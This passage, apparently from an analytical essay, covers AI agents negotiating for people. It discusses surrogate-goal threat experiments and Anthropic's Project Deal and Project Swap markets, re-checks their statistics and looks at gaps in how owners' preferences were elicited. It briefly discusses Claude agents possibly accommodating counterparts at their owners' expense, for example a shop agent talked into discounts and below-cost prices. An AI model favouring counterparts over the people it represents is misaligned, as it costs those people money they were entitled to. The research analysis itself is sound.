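The experiment has no second agent that chooses what to threaten, so it doesn't test whether threateners would switch to burning money. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. They also note that real targets have more than two options. David could answer the rumours with his own advertising campaign, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning banknotes would be. Threats that involve a third party raise a similar problem.

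A threatener might also know better than the agent how attractive each threat is to the threatener. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that one side or the other will often be unsure of this. Suppose David's agent believes that spreading the rumours would cost ScamCo $1,000, but it would actually cost $200. If the agent gives in 40 per cent of the time, ScamCo gains an average of $1,080 by threatening rumours, compared with $630 by threatening to burn $950. ScamCo will therefore keep threatening rumours, even though the agent follows its assigned preference perfectly.

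Once David expects ScamCo to do nothing worse than burn its own money, he has a reason to tell his agent to refuse more often. If ScamCo foresees this, it has no reason to switch. DiGiovanni discusses the general problem that an agent may bargain harder because it expects conflict to do less harm, and that its counterparts may then decline to take part. The arrangement therefore works only if ScamCo trusts the agent to act on its artificial goal even when David would rather it didn't.

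The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may follow the simple prompt much better. DiGiovanni plans to test whether current models recognise when arrangements such as surrogate goals would help, and whether they make commitments that rule them out. He reports informally that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the theory, even with extensive background material, but treating two threats alike requires less understanding. Researchers could run the simple prompt on a recent model with and without the standing instruction to ignore harmless threats. If the agent responded to both threats at the same rate only without that instruction, the conflict between the instruction and the goal would explain the earlier failures better than resistance to the goal would.

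## Claude agents bargaining for Anthropic employees

David, the restaurant owner in the extortion scenarios, was fictional, so the researchers could decide what he wanted. Real people already have preferences, and they may leave out something important when they describe them to an agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents bargained on behalf of 69 of the company's employees over belongings such as a snowboard, a broken bicycle and a lab-grown ruby.

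In December 2025, Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers went into the agent's prompt. A seller's minimum price works as a reservation value, but most of the prompt consisted of wishes, which don't specify a full utility function. For example, someone who asks for "a bike or some books" hasn't told the agent how many books would make up for not getting the bike.

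Each employee had $100 to spend. Anthropic paid this out afterwards as a gift card, plus what the person had earned from sales and minus what they had spent. The agents traded on the company's Slack, where a program gave them turns at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. They couldn't consult the employees once trading began.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each employee had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees learned which market was real only after answering a survey about all four. They then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

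### What a stronger model earned

Employees in the mixed markets were randomly assigned Haiku or Opus, and each employee's instructions stayed the same throughout. A consistent difference between the two models is therefore unlikely to come from the employees they represented. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents.

To compare prices, Anthropic used the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12, so these differences mattered. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures may overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding promising deals.

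Haiku asked $40 for the ruby and came down to $35. Opus asked $60 for the same ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Conceding too readily can't be Haiku's only fault, because the two agents had the same instructions and their prices differed before any haggling began. Haiku may have bargained poorly by underestimating what buyers would pay, but a stronger preference for pleasing them would also lead to a low asking price.

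### What asking for toughness earned

One employee told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another wanted colleagues to see them as nice rather than as a haggler. Claude later read all the interviews and classified each person's instructions as aggressive or not.

Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more. But these sellers had also stated asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, so Anthropic looked at how much of the range between a seller's two stated prices the agent captured:

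share captured = (sale price − minimum price) ÷ (asking price − minimum price)

On this measure, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. (Anthropic reports the effect as $0.95, although the measure is a fraction, so its size is hard to interpret.)

Whether this adjustment is right depends on why the asking prices were higher. Suppose two sellers each have a jacket and a minimum price of $20. One asks $60 and gets $40, while the other asks $40 and gets $30. Both sell halfway between their minimum and asking prices, so they score the same on this measure, although the first seller earned $10 more. That is fair if the first jacket is worth more. If the jackets are identical, the higher asking price was part of the first seller's toughness, and the adjustment removes an effect the seller wanted.

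Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. They paid $0.56 more on average, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, but its figures support this less firmly than they seem to. Anthropic gives a p-value with each estimate, which is the probability of a result at least that far from zero if there were no real effect. We can use the two together to calculate an approximate 95 per cent range. For aggressive buyers, the p-value of 0.778 means the estimate is 0.28 standard errors from zero. Dividing the size of the estimate, $0.56, by 0.28 gives a standard error of about $2. The range extends 1.96 standard errors, or about $4, on either side of the estimate.

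| Comparison | Estimated effect | p-value | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku, price received by seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Opus instead of Haiku, price paid by buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |
| Aggressive instructions, price paid by buyer | +$0.56 | 0.778 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |
| Opus instead of Haiku, chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 | 0 to +13 points |
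| Aggressive instructions, chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | 0.43 | −8 to +18 points |

The range for aggressive buyers includes a saving of $3.30, more than the estimated saving from having Opus. The estimated effects of Opus and of aggressive instructions on what buyers paid differ by $3.01. If the two estimates are roughly independent, the standard error of that difference is √(1.0² + 2.0²), or about $2.20, so chance could explain it. The two estimated effects on the probability of selling an item are almost the same.

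The effect of the instructions was harder to study than the effect of the model because each person's instructions stayed the same in all four markets. Anthropic could observe the same person with both models, but not with and without an aggressive agent. The estimates for aggressiveness therefore depend on differences among 69 people. Any mistakes Claude made in classifying the interviews would also tend to make the effect look smaller.

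### The cowboy and the hard bargainer

An employee named Rowan asked for an agent that talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck". The agent did so, mentioning drought and dust storms in an advertisement for a toy dog. Anthropic cites this as a reason to doubt that poor instruction-following explains why toughness had so little effect.

An agent can adopt a manner of speaking more easily than a strategy. It can sound like a cowboy just by choosing its words. To bargain hard, it has to decide how low to start, how long to hold out and whether the other side's refusal is final, and the price still depends on what the other side does. Rowan's agent sounded convincingly like a cowboy but didn't bargain hard. It said it had up to $100 for a bicycle, described the search as its last hope, and offered $55 when a seller asked for $75. They settled at $65. The requested character may have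 made the agent's bargaining worse, since a desperate buyer is in a weak position.

"Negotiate hard" is also vague, and vague goals seem easier to neglect. Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* describes a working paper in which Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University had eight models choose coffee in a simulated shop. When each product detail cost a simulated $10 to look up, the models picked the lowest price per unit of weight in 83 per cent of sessions if the goal specified it, but in only 29 per cent if the wording was vaguer. When lookups were free, the figures were 94 and 89 per cent. The task involved no bargaining, but the results suggest that an agent given a vague instruction may do less than its owner meant.

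The contrast between the cowboy and the hard bargainers is not quite fair, because Rowan's agent is one memorable case, while the finding on toughness is an average over many people. Anthropic also judged the cowboy by its messages and the hard bargainers by their prices, so the aggressive agents may have sounded as tough as Rowan's sounded forlorn. A researcher would have to look at their opening offers and concessions to know whether they followed their instructions. In the camera negotiations that Oh and colleagues studied, a lower opening price from the seller led to a lower final price. If aggressive buyers in Project Deal opened lower, they may have lost the advantage by conceding faster.

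Since the employees chose their own instructions, differences between the employees could also hide a real effect of the instructions. Anthropic compared what different buyers paid the same seller, but not always for the same item. Suppose a seller has a lamp worth $10 and a bicycle worth $60. An aggressive buyer gets the bicycle for $50, and a friendly one buys the lamp for $10. The aggressive buyer paid $10 less than the bicycle was worth, but the comparison shows that buyer paying $40 more than the friendly one.

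Anthropic's later *Project Swap* (2026) avoids some of this problem. Agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. Anthropic itself then varied the models and instructions while re-running each market dozens of times. The model again affected the agents' negotiating results more than the instructions did. This is better evidence for the ranking than Project Deal provides, because differences between owners can't explain the result.

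Still, other instructions may matter more than a request for toughness. Anthropic notes that its result is somewhat in tension with a 2025 experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people also instructed agents to negotiate for them. According to *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), people's personality traits affected the agents' behaviour in that experiment through the instructions, and outcomes varied more, although even splits remained common. Liang and Xu cite the same experiment as evidence that results still depend on whom the agent represents. Both findings could be right, because Anthropic classified each interview only by whether it asked for aggression, whereas instructions can also differ in prices, priorities and limits.

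The friendly setting doesn't obviously explain the result. The traders were colleagues with free money, selling things they no longer needed, and Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive. But soft counterparts should be the easiest to exploit, so an agent that bargained hard should have done well. The setting could have mattered if the aggressive agents softened because they knew they were dealing with colleagues. Alternatively, sellers may have ignored low offers because someone else was interested, in which case toughness would lose a buyer deals without lowering the price of the ones that closed.

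Claude may also tend to accommodate people whatever its owner asks for. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. According to passages of Anthropic's account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, employees talked it into numerous discounts, and it priced some goods below cost without researching what they were worth. Such a tendency could cancel out a request to bargain hard. However, Sonnet 3.7 is an older model, it was dealing with people who enjoyed testing it, and its failure to check prices shows carelessness as much as generosity.

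### Preferences that the prompt leaves out

In the haggling and trading games, a researcher can check each deal against the numbers in the prompt. Anthropic had to ask people whether they were happy, and in its survey the advantage of having Opus largely disappeared. Of the 28 employees who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, ranking them without knowing which model was which. Satisfaction with individual deals was slightly but not significantly higher with Opus. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals averaged 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku.

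Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice that they were worse off. That may be true, but the survey is imprecise. With 28 people, a result of 17 to 11 is compatible with anything from about 40 to 78 per cent of people preferring Opus. The fairness averages are also hard to interpret, because a deal that is unfair to the buyer and one that is unfair to the seller can average out to 4. If Opus got better deals as both buyer and seller, those advantages could cancel out.

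The 11 people who preferred Haiku's results may not have overlooked anything either. They ranked whole sets of purchases and sales, and someone might prefer paying $3 too much for the right book to getting a bargain on the wrong one. The employee who wanted to seem nice might even consider a lower selling price a success. Price was only part of what these owners wanted, and Anthropic doesn't know how much weight each of them gave it.

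One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had inferred his taste so accurately from so little information. But a second snowboard adds little for someone who already has one, whereas in the trading games the fourth unit of a good was worth as much as the first.

The interview probably never covered what he already owned. If so, the agent made the purchase because its prompt lacked a fact that the owner probably thought too obvious to mention, not because it misjudged the snowboard's value given the information it had, haggled poorly or pursued a rival goal. A person shopping for a friend might have checked, but the agent couldn't ask once trading had started.

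Other instructions leave almost nothing to check. An employee named Mikaela told her agent that it could buy a gift for itself, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3, within the $5 limit it had given the seller. The choice of ping-pong balls can't be judged right or wrong, because Mikaela left the preferences to Claude.

In the book market, each participant talked to Claude for about five minutes and also ranked ten books, which gave Anthropic a separate record of what they wanted. The agent's own ranking agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of the 45 possible pairs, compared with half for random guessing. An agent that followed its own ranking perfectly would therefore still pick the wrong book from a pair about four times in ten. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their owners, and less because of how the agents traded.
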